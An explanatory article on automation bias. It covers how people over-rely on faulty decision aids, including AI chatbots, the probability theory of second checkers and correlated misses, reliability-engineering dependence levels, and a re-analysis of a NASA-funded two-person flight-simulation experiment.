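# Groups and individuals checking automated decision aids

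## Aids that err and the ways people can share a decision

An automated decision aid raises alerts, recommends actions or makes predictions, while a person makes the final decision. Examples include cockpit warning systems, programs that mark suspicious areas on X-rays, and chatbots that suggest diagnoses. All of them make mistakes. Organizations that use them often assign two or more people to the same task, hoping that one will notice what another misses.

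*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a flight simulation in which students worked in pairs, one as pilot and one as co-pilot. Occasionally the monitoring aid displayed a message that a gauge had entered its red zone and that the pilot should press a button. The gauge itself, just below the message on the same screen, showed a normal reading. Both students knew from their training that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, so one of them should have noticed the error. Whether two people are more likely than one to notice is harder to answer than it seems, partly because "more likely" can mean several things.

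### When the aid is wrong

An aid makes an error when it gives wrong advice or fails to report something it should. The false red-zone message is an example of wrong advice. The aid in the simulation also sometimes failed to report a gauge that had gone into the red.

An aid's error is separate from the person's response to it. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, the gauge is in the red but no message appears, so nobody presses the button. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong advice despite other available information that contradicts it, for example by pressing the button when the message appears but the gauge is normal.

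Both errors are common among people who work alone. In the first experiment in Skitka's report, 80 undergraduates responded to 100 events during simulated flights, half of them with the aid and half without. The aid failed to report six events, of which students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, so taking the aid away would have made overall performance worse.

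Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to use an aid's output in place of one's own search for information. Some writers define it more narrowly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, which covers commission errors but not omission errors.

The wider definition seems better, because people may go wrong mainly by not looking. In another of her studies, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. She also told them how reliable each source was. With all this information in front of them, the students generally went with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the commission errors in the simulator came from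 students who never checked the gauge, rather than from students who checked it and still sided with the computer. The written scenario involved no workload or time pressure, so it cannot settle the question. If the explanation is right, a second person can correct the mistake of someone who didn't look, but only by looking at the gauge instead of also relying on the aid.

Studies of AI advice mostly measure errors as overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of correct recommendations that the person rejects. For example, if a doctor accepts six of a program's ten wrong diagnoses and rejects five of its 50 correct ones, her overreliance is 60 percent and her underreliance is 10 percent. Overreliance is broader than commission error because it includes accepting wrong advice even when the person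 had no way to detect the error.

Overreliance and underreliance both describe behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is a state of mind, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Researchers study underreliance less, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that it can do as much harm.

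A single figure for how often people follow advice does not show how often they reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants were not especially deferential and overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. So they rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice (20.8 out of 75) and accepted about 61 percent of the wrong advice (15.3 out of 25).

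### How readily individuals accept wrong advice

People still do this with current AI systems. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in all. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that language models tend to get wrong, and the model they used was almost always wrong.

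In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the time, while those who could ask for the AI's answer declined 3 percent of the time. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2 percent, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. Mean confidence, measured in one experiment on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Paying ten cents for each correct answer and deducting ten for each wrong one led people to ask the AI less often and do somewhat better, but still worse than people without AI.

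These figures shouldn't be read as the error rates of ordinary AI use, because the researchers built the task so that the advice would fail. They say nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right. The loss of these answers seems to be the finding most relevant to shared decisions, because saying "I don't know" often leads a person to ask a colleague. An aid that suppresses such answers could also suppress requests for a second opinion, but this is a guess, since the participants had no colleagues to ask.

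In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a chatbot that was wrong only about half the time. Participants were given seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult the chatbot, which gave either the correct answer or the tempting one. When people consulted it, they failed to follow correct advice 7.3 percent of the time (underreliance) and followed wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time (overreliance). People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong one.

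Experience with a bad aid does not reliably teach people to stop following it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer in one conversation after another. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow such a chatbot 21 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those who never learned it. Many workplaces resemble the second condition, since a radiologist or a loan officer may find out months later, or never, that the aid was wrong.

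Professional training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Physicians whose advice contained no planted errors scored 84.9 percent, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. The second score includes the three cases with unaltered advice, so the drop on the affected cases was probably larger.

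These percentages cannot be ranked against each other because the studies count different things. Shaw and Nave count only the puzzles on which a participant chose to open the chat. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which excludes anyone who would have made the same mistake unaided. A simpler rule would count that person as overreliant.

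### Who sees the aid, and who sees whose answer

A second person can enter the decision in several ways. They differ in what each person knows at the moment of judging.

| Arrangement | Who sees the aid's output | Who sees whose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two people monitor at once | Both, at the same time | Neither has to see the other's; either can raise the alarm |
| One person checks after the other | The first person; the checker only if the procedure allows it | The checker may or may not see the first person's answer |
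| A crew with assigned roles | Usually both | The monitoring member sees what the acting member does; the acting member learns the other's view only if the other speaks up |
| A group that must agree | Usually everyone | Everyone hears the others before the group settles on one answer |

In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied the first arrangement using a laboratory task that mimics a chemical plant's control room. Some of their 36 participants worked alone, with sole responsibility. Others were told that a crewmate would monitor the same automated process in parallel and share responsibility. This set-up is suited to testing for social loafing, a person's loss of effort when others contribute to the same result.

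People often check one after the other when the first person produces something a colleague can inspect, such as a prepared dose or a written report. In an independent check, the checker does not see the other person's result. In a shared check, two people work together, or the checker sees the first result before starting. The checker may see the aid's output in either case. Suppose that a pharmacy program recommends ten times the correct dose and one pharmacist accepts it. A second pharmacist, who has not seen the first one's answer, reads the same recommendation on the same screen. The second check is independent of the first pharmacist but not of the program. The wrong recommendation is a common cause, meaning a single factor that can make both checkers fail.

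In a crew with assigned roles, the work is deliberately unequal. The pilot in the NASA-funded simulation steered and pressed every button, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked on multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Such a crew gives one answer, the pilot's, so a co-pilot who notices that a gauge is normal can influence that answer only by telling the pilot, and only if the pilot listens.

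When a panel of four must agree on an application and has an AI's risk score to consult, a member who notices that the score is based on the wrong person's records also has to persuade the other three. Members may write down their own judgments before they see the score, or they may see it first and start the discussion from there.

### What to compare a group with

Researchers who study these arrangements make three comparisons, which people who cite the research often treat as one. They can compare a person in the company of others with the same kind of person alone, a real group with one person, or a real group with a nominal group, meaning people who worked apart and whose results the researcher combines afterwards. A nominal group of two people is called a nominal pair.

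An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that an aid in a control room makes 100 errors in a year.

- An operator on duty alone catches 60 of them.
- When two operators share the shift, each looks a little less carefully and catches 50. They catch 25 of the same errors, so between them they catch 75.
- Two operators who work apart catch 60 each. If 36 of those are the same errors, their combined list contains 84.

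Each operator catches 10 fewer errors when working with a partner than when working alone. Together, the pair still catches 15 more than one operator working alone, but 9 fewer than two people could have caught by working separately. In this control room, adding a second operator makes people careless but still makes the plant safer.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A manager deciding whether to hire a second operator needs to compare the real pair with one person. A hospital that already pays two people to check, and is choosing whether they check together or apart, needs to compare the real pair with the nominal pair. Comparing someone working in the company of another person with someone working alone helps explain a disappointing result, but it can't show by itself that the result is disappointing.

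Individual scores alone don't determine the group's result, which also depends on how many of the same errors the members catch. If the two operators still catch 50 errors each, but 45 of those are the same, perhaps because both notice only the obvious ones, they catch 55 between them. That is fewer than the 60 that one operator working alone catches.

All of these totals assume that one person catching an error is enough. That is reasonable when either operator can stop the process. It is too generous for the panel that must agree, where a member may be right and lose the argument, so a nominal group that counts any single catch sets an unfairly high standard for that panel. Letting either person veto the aid also means that either can veto correct advice, so a pair that catches more of the aid's errors may also reject more of its good recommendations.

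## How much a second checker can add in theory

In the invented control room, two operators working separately each caught 60 of 100 errors, and 36 of those errors were the same. That is the overlap expected by chance, since 60 percent of 60 is 36. The second operator therefore caught 24 errors that the first missed. Real pairs can overlap far more, and the second person then adds less.

### Two people and one error

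Let p be the probability that a person catches an aid error, meaning that the person notices it and objects. The person misses it with probability q = 1 − p. If one person's miss makes the other's neither more nor less likely, both miss with probability q², and at least one of them catches the error with probability

1 − (1 − p)².

With p = 0.3, two people together catch 51 percent of the errors. The second person adds 21 percentage points, not 30, because the two people catch some of the same errors. A value of 0.3 is realistic for people using a persuasive aid. Shaw and Nave's participants resisted about 20 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, and participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rejected about 39 percent of wrong advice.

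A pair does worse if the two people tend to miss the same errors. At worst, the second person misses everything the first one misses, and then both miss with probability q instead of q². The correlation r between their misses measures how far the pair has moved from q² towards q:

P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q).

| Correlation between misses | Both miss (p = 0.3) | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
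| r = 0 | 49% | 51% |
| r = 0.5 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| r = 1 | 70% | 30% |

Rearranging the formula shows that the second person adds (1 − r)·p(1 − p) to what one person catches. For independent checkers, this gain is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 25 points. At p = 0.95 it is only 4.75 points, but that is 95 percent of the errors the first person missed. Where a single missed error can kill someone, the number of errors that remain is probably a better measure of the second checker's value than the points gained.

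The correlation can also be negative. If two people with p = 0.3 divide the instruments between them so that they never catch the same error, together they catch 60 percent of errors, more than independent checkers would.

### Why two people miss the same errors

Two people can miss the same errors without ever talking to each other. Suppose that half of an aid's errors contradict something on the display, and each person independently catches 60 percent of those. The other half come from faulty records that neither person can see. Each person then catches 30 percent of all errors. Together they catch 84 percent of the visible errors, or 42 percent of all errors, compared with 51 percent if their detections were independent across all errors. Even ten such people could catch no more than 50 percent. The correlation between the two people's detections is about 0.43, and it comes entirely from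 the mix of visible and hidden errors.

Shared training can have the same effect. Two radiologists who learned where to look from the same teachers will tend to overlook the same places.

Wrong advice from a shared aid lowers p for both people, because it gives both a reason to believe the wrong answer. It also raises r if some wrong recommendations are more convincing than others, since the convincing ones will fool both people. The correlation looks higher still when researchers count all decisions and not just the aid's errors. For example, an aid might be right 90 percent of the time, and two people might each reject 10 percent of its correct advice and accept 70 percent of its wrong advice. Even if they decide independently once they have seen the advice, the correlation between their mistakes over all decisions is about 0.24, because their mistakes cluster on the occasions when the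 aid is wrong.

A second check adds less when both checks can fail for the same reason. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) consider a technician who calibrates three safety settings with the same test equipment. If he got each setting wrong independently 1 percent of the time, he would get all three wrong once in a million attempts. But they estimate that he also sets up the test equipment wrongly 1 percent of the time, which makes every calibration wrong unless he notices. His main protection is that he may become suspicious when the second setting also seems to need adjusting. They guess that he does so 90 percent of the time, so all three settings end up wrong about once in a thousand attempts. These numbers are expert judgments, but the thousandfold difference arises because the calibrations depend on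 the same equipment, just as two people who consult the same aid both depend on it.

How much a second checker can add therefore depends on whether the people are independent or the evidence is. The two pharmacists who read the same wrong dose on the same screen are independent people with the same evidence. If the second pharmacist instead works out the dose from the patient's weight and a printed reference before opening the program, the evidence differs as well. Two pilots who talk constantly are not independent people, but they have different evidence if one watches the aid and the other watches the gauges.

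### How much effort a pair can afford to lose

So far each person has checked as carefully in company as alone. Suppose instead that each person's catch rate falls from p to kp, where k is the share of the original rate that remains. Two independent checkers then catch 1 − (1 − kp)². Setting this equal to p, the catch rate of one fully attentive person, gives the break-even point:

k = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p.

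With p = 0.8, k is about 0.69, so each person's catch rate can fall from 80 percent to about 55 percent before the pair does worse than one person working alone. The control room operators' catch rate fell from 60 to 50 percent. They kept 83 percent of their original rate and needed to keep only 61 percent for the pair to match one person alone.

Correlation leaves less room. In general, the pair breaks even when kp + (1 − r)·kp(1 − kp) = p.

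| One person's catch rate alone | Break-even k, r = 0 | Break-even k, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The better the checkers, the less their catch rates can fall before a pair does worse than one person working alone. A person who catches 95 percent of errors alone leaves little for a partner to add, so if r = 0.5, a drop of 5 percent in each person's catch rate is enough to make the pair worse. If r = 1, any drop is enough. The formula takes k as given. Incentive models are used to estimate how much effort people would choose, but only experiments can show how much their catch rates actually fall.

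If an operator's catch rate falls from 80 to 60 percent because he counts on a colleague, the colleague has to catch half of what he misses just to make up for it. Some colleagues would catch far less. Swain and Guttmann consider a supervisor who tells an operator to reopen a valve and wrongly believes the operator has done it. They estimate a 90 percent chance that the supervisor won't discover the mistake, because people so rarely forget a single spoken instruction that supervisors seldom check. The operator has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of forgetting, so the chance that he forgets and the supervisor doesn't notice is 0.9 in 1,000. They round this to 1 in 1,000 and advise analysts to give the supervisor no credit. If the operator became even 12 percent more likely to forget because he expected the supervisor to check, the valve would stay closed more often than it would without the supervisor.

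### Who has to object

At p = 0.3, a second person adds 21 percentage points only if either person alone can override the aid. If both must object, they catch p², or 9 percent, of its errors. If a majority of three must object, they catch 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 21.6 percent. Both of these rules catch fewer errors than one person working alone, who catches 30 percent.

The rule that catches the most errors also produces the most false objections. The same formulas give the probability of a false objection when p is replaced by the probability that a person rejects correct advice. The table assumes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and people who judge independently and each object to 30 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the correct ones.

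| Rule | Wrong recommendations caught, of 100 | Correct recommendations rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 30 | 90 |
| Two people, either can stop | 51 | 171 |
| Two people, both must object | 9 | 9 |
| Three people, majority | 22 | 25 |
| Three people, anyone can stop | 66 | 244 |

Adding a second checker who can also stop the decision produces 21 more caught errors and 81 more false objections. On these numbers, the second checker is worth adding only if catching an error matters about four times as much as avoiding a false objection. That is the case if an objection means a minute of extra checking and a missed error means a tenfold overdose. If each objection permanently reversed the advice and all mistakes were equally serious, obeying the aid would give 900 correct decisions, compared with 840 for one checker and 780 for two checkers with a veto each.

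Correlation also reduces the number of false objections the second person adds, because both people tend to object to the same correct recommendations, perhaps the ones that look odd.

### Majorities and the jury theorem

The case for deciding by majority usually rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority, and a very large group is almost certain to. For example, if each voter has an 80 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time in a group of three and 94.2 percent in a group of five. Adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong. With a 30 percent chance of each voter being right, the majority is right 21.6 percent of the time in a group of three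 and 16.3 percent in a group of five.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of the original theorem: there are exactly two options, each voter picks one, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. Groups that use an aid often violate the last two assumptions together, and average scores can hide this.

Each person in the table above accepts 810 of the 900 correct recommendations and rejects 30 of the 100 wrong ones, and so is right 84 percent of the time. A very large panel of such people, deciding by majority vote, would be right about 90 percent of the time, the same as the aid. It would accept almost all of the correct advice but also almost all of the wrong advice, because each member is right only 30 percent of the time when the aid is wrong. A panel of seven would do slightly better, at about 91 percent, but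 adding more members would bring the figure back down towards 90.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If something the voters share can push the whole group below an even chance of being right, adding voters cannot reduce the majority's error rate below a certain floor. If the shared factor only adds noise and never pushes the group below even odds, the majority still approaches certainty, but more slowly. The paper also shows that the vote shares of n voters with correlation γ vary as much as those of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand voters vary as much as those of about ten independent voters. The formula describes the spread of votes, so it does not give the chance that at least one person catches an error.

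Unanimous agreement is much less reassuring when the members of a group tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right, this happens about once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. The simulation is of AI advisers, but the arithmetic would be the same for people.

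For a pair, p and r fully determine the result, but for larger groups they don't. *More, better or different?* (2024) points out that correlations between pairs of voters do not determine how often the whole group errs together. For example, if three people each catch half of the errors and their misses are uncorrelated in every pair, together they can catch anywhere from 75 to 100 percent of the errors.

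*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that people should not invoke the theorem without evidence that the voters are competent. This objection seems more serious for groups with an aid, and the evidence has to concern the cases where the aid is wrong. The experiments on AI advice suggest that people are often right less than half the time in those cases, and a majority vote then removes some of the correct objections.

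### Dependence levels from nuclear safety

Reliability engineers seldom know r, so they assign it by judgment. The most widely used scheme is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's handbook. An analyst estimates how often a person would fail at a task in isolation, chooses one of five levels of dependence on the preceding task, and calculates how often the person fails when the preceding task has already failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reprints the five formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition. In the table, q is the probability that the second person misses an error when working alone.

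| Level of dependence | Chance that the second person also misses | Worked value for q = 10% | Pair's catch rate if each catches 30% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 10% | 51% |
| Low | (1 + 19q)/20 | 14.5% | 50% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q)/7 | 22.9% | 48% |
| High | (1 + q)/2 | 55% | 40.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

Yang and Park show that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)q, where a is the degree of dependence. If both people have the same miss rate q, multiplying by q gives the probability that both miss, q² + a·q(1 − q), so a is the correlation r. The value of r is 0.05 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 0.5 for high.

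Low dependence makes a difference of only one percentage point for the weak checkers in the last column, but it matters much more for good ones. Two people who each miss 1 percent of errors would both miss 1 error in 10,000 if they were independent, about 6 at low dependence, and about 50 at high dependence. Even a slight correlation can therefore account for most of the errors that both people miss in workplaces that rely on very low error rates.

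Swain and Guttmann regard zero dependence between a worker and the person checking their work as "most unusual" and complete dependence as unlikely. They expect more dependence when the two people have similar training, status and responsibilities, and when their tasks are close in time and space. They advise analysts who are unsure between two levels of dependence to choose the higher. By these standards, two pharmacists of equal rank who read the same screen a few minutes apart would probably count as highly dependent.

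The handbook leaves out negative dependence, which Herberger and Boring of Idaho National Laboratory describe as an error making a later success more likely. For example, a checker who knows that a colleague is careless might look harder. Swain and Guttmann considered such cases rare in nuclear plants, where people usually cooperate.

The levels have a weak basis. Swain and Guttmann first tried setting low, moderate and high dependence at about 25, 50 and 75 percent, but dropped these values because the step from zero to low dependence seemed too large. They chose the present values, which they called interim, because the results were believable. Yang and Park note that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. In a newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts instead work out how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action, then recalculate the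 probability that the action fails.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from data, using student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from 20 to 100 percent. Each estimate is based on only one or two joint failures, and the same operator performed both actions in a pair, so the estimates are weak evidence about dependence between two people. Dependence tended to be lower when the two actions used different parts of the display. This fits the idea that separate evidence helps, but the sample is far too small to rely on.

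Their method would work for two people who check the same aid. Researchers would need the second person's overall miss rate q and the share s of the first person's misses that the second person also misses. If the two people are equally good, then r = (s − q)/(1 − q). In the control room where each operator caught 50 of 100 errors and 45 of those were the same, the second operator missed 45 of the 50 errors that the first missed. This gives s = 0.9, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8.

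## Two-person crews compared with people working alone

In theory, a second person helps most when each person catches about half of an aid's errors. Students working alone in Skitka's flight simulation resisted about a third of the aid's wrong instructions, which is not far from half, so a second student who judged independently would have caught many of the errors the first one missed. But when Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and others compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, they found no significant difference in the rate of either omission or commission errors.

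This is the best-known experiment on whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals do. It is good evidence that the pairs did not perform like two independent checkers, but much weaker evidence that the second person made no difference.

### What the aid did to people working alone

Students in the simulation did several jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and pressed one of two buttons whenever their aircraft passed a marked point. In addition, they watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever one entered its red zone.

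In the first experiment, where everyone worked alone, students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events that it failed to report, while students without it missed only 3 percent. The events were therefore easy to notice for anyone watching the instruments, and having the aid led people to watch them less.

In principle, a second person could have prevented nearly all of these misses. If a co-pilot had ignored the aid and watched the instruments as carefully as the students without an aid did, a crew would have missed only about 1 percent of these events.

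The students relied on the aid even though they estimated that it reported only about 81 percent of events. It actually reported 94 percent. Relying on it usually helped. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students with it responded correctly 94 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for students without it.

After the flights, Skitka asked the students with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The 39 students already knew how their flights had gone when they answered, so some may have been explaining their mistakes after the fact. Still, the correlations suggest that people can hand responsibility to a machine much as they might hand it to a colleague, in which case a student in a crew could hand it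 to the aid or to the other student.

### How the crew experiment worked

For the second experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students, who took part for course credit. Ninety-six worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. Each one- or two-person crew completed four simulated flights, with six chances to make each type of error.

In each pair, the researchers randomly chose one student to be the pilot, who had the same tasks as a person working alone. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers to solve while helping to watch for events. Both students learned all the tasks, and the researchers told them that both were responsible for monitoring.

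Crews might have done better or worse than people working alone. Two people have more chances than one to notice a problem, but the presence of others can also change how each person behaves. Skitka cites the psychologist Robert Zajonc's 1965 theory that company strengthens whatever response a person is already most inclined to make. She assumed that this response was watching the instruments, so company should have made the students more vigilant. But students working alone had followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, so they may have been more inclined to obey the aid, and company would then have strengthened that tendency. Social loafing would also have reduced the benefit of a second person.

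The experiment tested two other remedies at the same time. One was training, which came in three versions:

- Normal training told students that they could check the aid's messages against the gauges and the map.
- Verification training told them that they must do so.
- Automation bias training also told them that they must, and in addition explained what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them.

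The other remedy was a prompt. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

In all of these conditions, verifying meant comparing the aid with the instruments. No version of the training told crew members to check each other. The co-pilot did not have to confirm a reading before the pilot pressed a button, and the pilot did not have to announce each action beforehand. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a second person is present and shares responsibility for monitoring, but not what happens when a procedure makes each person check the other, as airline crews' callouts do.

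### Results

Across pairs and solo performers, crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible of each kind. Skitka does not give separate averages for the two groups in her report to NASA. Neither crew size nor the "Verify" prompt had a significant effect on either type of error. Training had a significant effect on commission errors but not on omission errors.

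| Training | Average commission errors, of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: students can verify | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Verification: students must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Automation bias: errors explained, and students must verify | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Students who learned about automation bias made about a third fewer commission errors than students with normal training, but they still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. The training left omission errors unchanged, and the reason is unclear. A wrong message may remind a trained student to check at that moment, whereas nothing reminds the student when a message is missing, so catching the problem requires scanning the instruments throughout the flight.

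The evidence for the training effect is weaker than the report suggests. The report gives an F statistic of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, but the averages and standard deviations in the table imply about 3.8. The table's figures agree with the report's overall standard deviation, so the mistake is probably in the F statistic. A value of 3.8 is still significant, since the threshold is about 3.1, and the advantage of automation bias training over normal training also remains.

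Training that explained automation bias led to 0.72 fewer errors than verification training, but the standard error is about 0.46, so the difference could easily be chance, although the report describes it as significant. The difference of 0.53 between verification training and normal training could also easily be chance. The experiment cannot show that telling people to verify is useless, or that explaining automation bias works better than firmly telling them to verify.

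### How large a benefit the experiment could have detected

A non-significant result can mean that there was no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. We can judge which is more likely here by comparing the benefit that independent checkers would produce with the smallest benefit that an experiment with 48 pairs and 48 people working alone could detect.

The overall average of 3.25 commission errors is a rough estimate of how many a person makes alone, and it means following 54 percent of the wrong instructions. If two people judged independently and either could prevent the error, both would follow a wrong instruction 29 percent of the time (0.54²). A pair would then make about 1.8 commission errors, 1.5 fewer than one person. If pairs did better than people working alone, the true solo average would be somewhat higher than 3.25, but the predicted benefit would still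 be about 1.4.

The number of commission errors varied a lot between crews, with a standard deviation of 1.88. With 48 crews of each size, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

1.88 × √(1/48 + 1/48) ≈ 0.38.

A difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level if it is at least about twice its standard error, or about 0.76 errors here. To give the experiment an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 1.1 errors. The next table shows what the experiment could have detected at different degrees of overlap between the two people's errors, measured by the correlation r from the theory of a second check.

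| Correlation between the two people's misses | Expected reduction in commission errors per crew | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1.5 | 97% |
| r = 0.25 | 1.1 | 83% |
| r = 0.5 | 0.7 | 49% |
| r = 0.75 | 0.4 | 16% |

If the pairs had worked as two independent checkers, the experiment would almost certainly have shown it. Independence also predicts about 1.3 fewer omission errors per crew, and the experiment had roughly a 93 percent chance of detecting a reduction of that size. So it seems safe to conclude that these pairs did not do as well as two independent checkers would have.

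The experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit. At r = 0.5, which reliability engineers would call high dependence, a second person would prevent more than a fifth of commission errors, and the experiment would fail to detect this about half the time. Even if pairs and people working alone had made the same average number of errors, the data would be consistent with a true benefit or harm of up to about 0.75 errors per crew.

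Even independent judges would prevent fewer errors than this if some wrong messages were more convincing than others. If three of the six wrong instructions each fooled 80 percent of people and the other three each fooled 28 percent, the average person would still make about 3.25 commission errors, but a pair of independent judges would prevent only 1.1 of them instead of 1.5. The experiment would probably have detected this smaller effect too, but with less certainty.

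The researchers could have avoided this guesswork by comparing the real pairs with nominal pairs made up of solo performers who had the same training. That comparison would automatically account for some messages being more convincing than others.

The experiment was even less able to show whether training helps pairs more than it helps individuals. Each training condition had only 16 pairs and 16 people working alone. The experiment would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference only if training prevented about 2.6 more commission errors per pair than per individual, out of a possible six. A second person might therefore still be more useful once both people know what to look for.

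### Why the co-pilot may have added little

Pairs may have done no better than individuals for several reasons, and the error counts do not distinguish between them. Each student may have looked at the instruments less because another student was there. If their judgments were otherwise independent, each person's chance of resisting a wrong instruction would have had to fall from 46 to 26 percent for the pair to do no better than one person. That would be a very large loss of effort. The two students may instead have looked as often as they would have alone but missed the same things, or the co-pilot may have noticed errors but failed to stop the pilot.

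The co-pilot's other work is a simpler explanation, because a co-pilot multiplying 47 by 68 is not looking at the gauges. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete for their attention. The multiplication problems created this competition. They also left a visible record of the co-pilot's work, while nobody could easily see how often the co-pilot glanced at the gauges.

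A co-pilot with little time to look could have been completely independent of the pilot and still have made almost no measurable difference. Suppose that the pilot resists 46 percent of wrong instructions and the busy co-pilot catches only 9 percent. The co-pilot then prevents about 0.3 commission errors per crew, a benefit the experiment had only about a 12 percent chance of detecting. The crew would have had much less than two people's worth of monitoring even though nobody loafed.

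The experiment is still realistic in this respect, since many workplaces assign a second checker who is busy with something else. But its result supports limited conclusions about checkers whose only job is to check.

The pilot's control of the buttons also mattered, probably more for commission errors than for omission errors. When a gauge went into the red without a message, it stayed there for ten seconds unless the pilot responded. A co-pilot who noticed had some time to speak, and the pilot had little reason to object. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the pilot could obey it immediately, so the co-pilot had to read the message, check the gauge and object before the pilot pressed the button. The researchers counted a commission error as soon as the pilot made the response that the aid had asked for, even if the co-pilot objected a moment later.

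The calculation for independent checkers therefore overestimates the co-pilot's contribution, because it assumes that either person can prevent the error. A fairer test of what the co-pilot noticed would either let the co-pilot cancel an instruction or record the co-pilot's judgment separately. Skitka's experiment measured what the whole crew did, which matters more for safety but reveals less about the cause.

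### Students and professional pilots

The participants were students who had practised for five minutes and faced no consequences for mistakes. Professional pilots have more to lose and know their instruments far better. They also train to monitor each other, which might make them better at using a partner's checks.

Expertise alone does not remove automation bias. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens, fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also concludes that the bias affects experts as well as novices. These findings concern whether people make the errors, so they leave open whether professionals gain more from a partner than students do.

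Alongside the student experiment, NASA's Ames Research Center ran one with pilots, which Mosier, Skitka and two co-authors published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. According to Skitka's report, the pilots flew in two-person crews in a simulator called the mini-ACFS, and automation bias remained a problem. She describes the experiment only briefly and doesn't mention any instruction for the pilots to verify each other.

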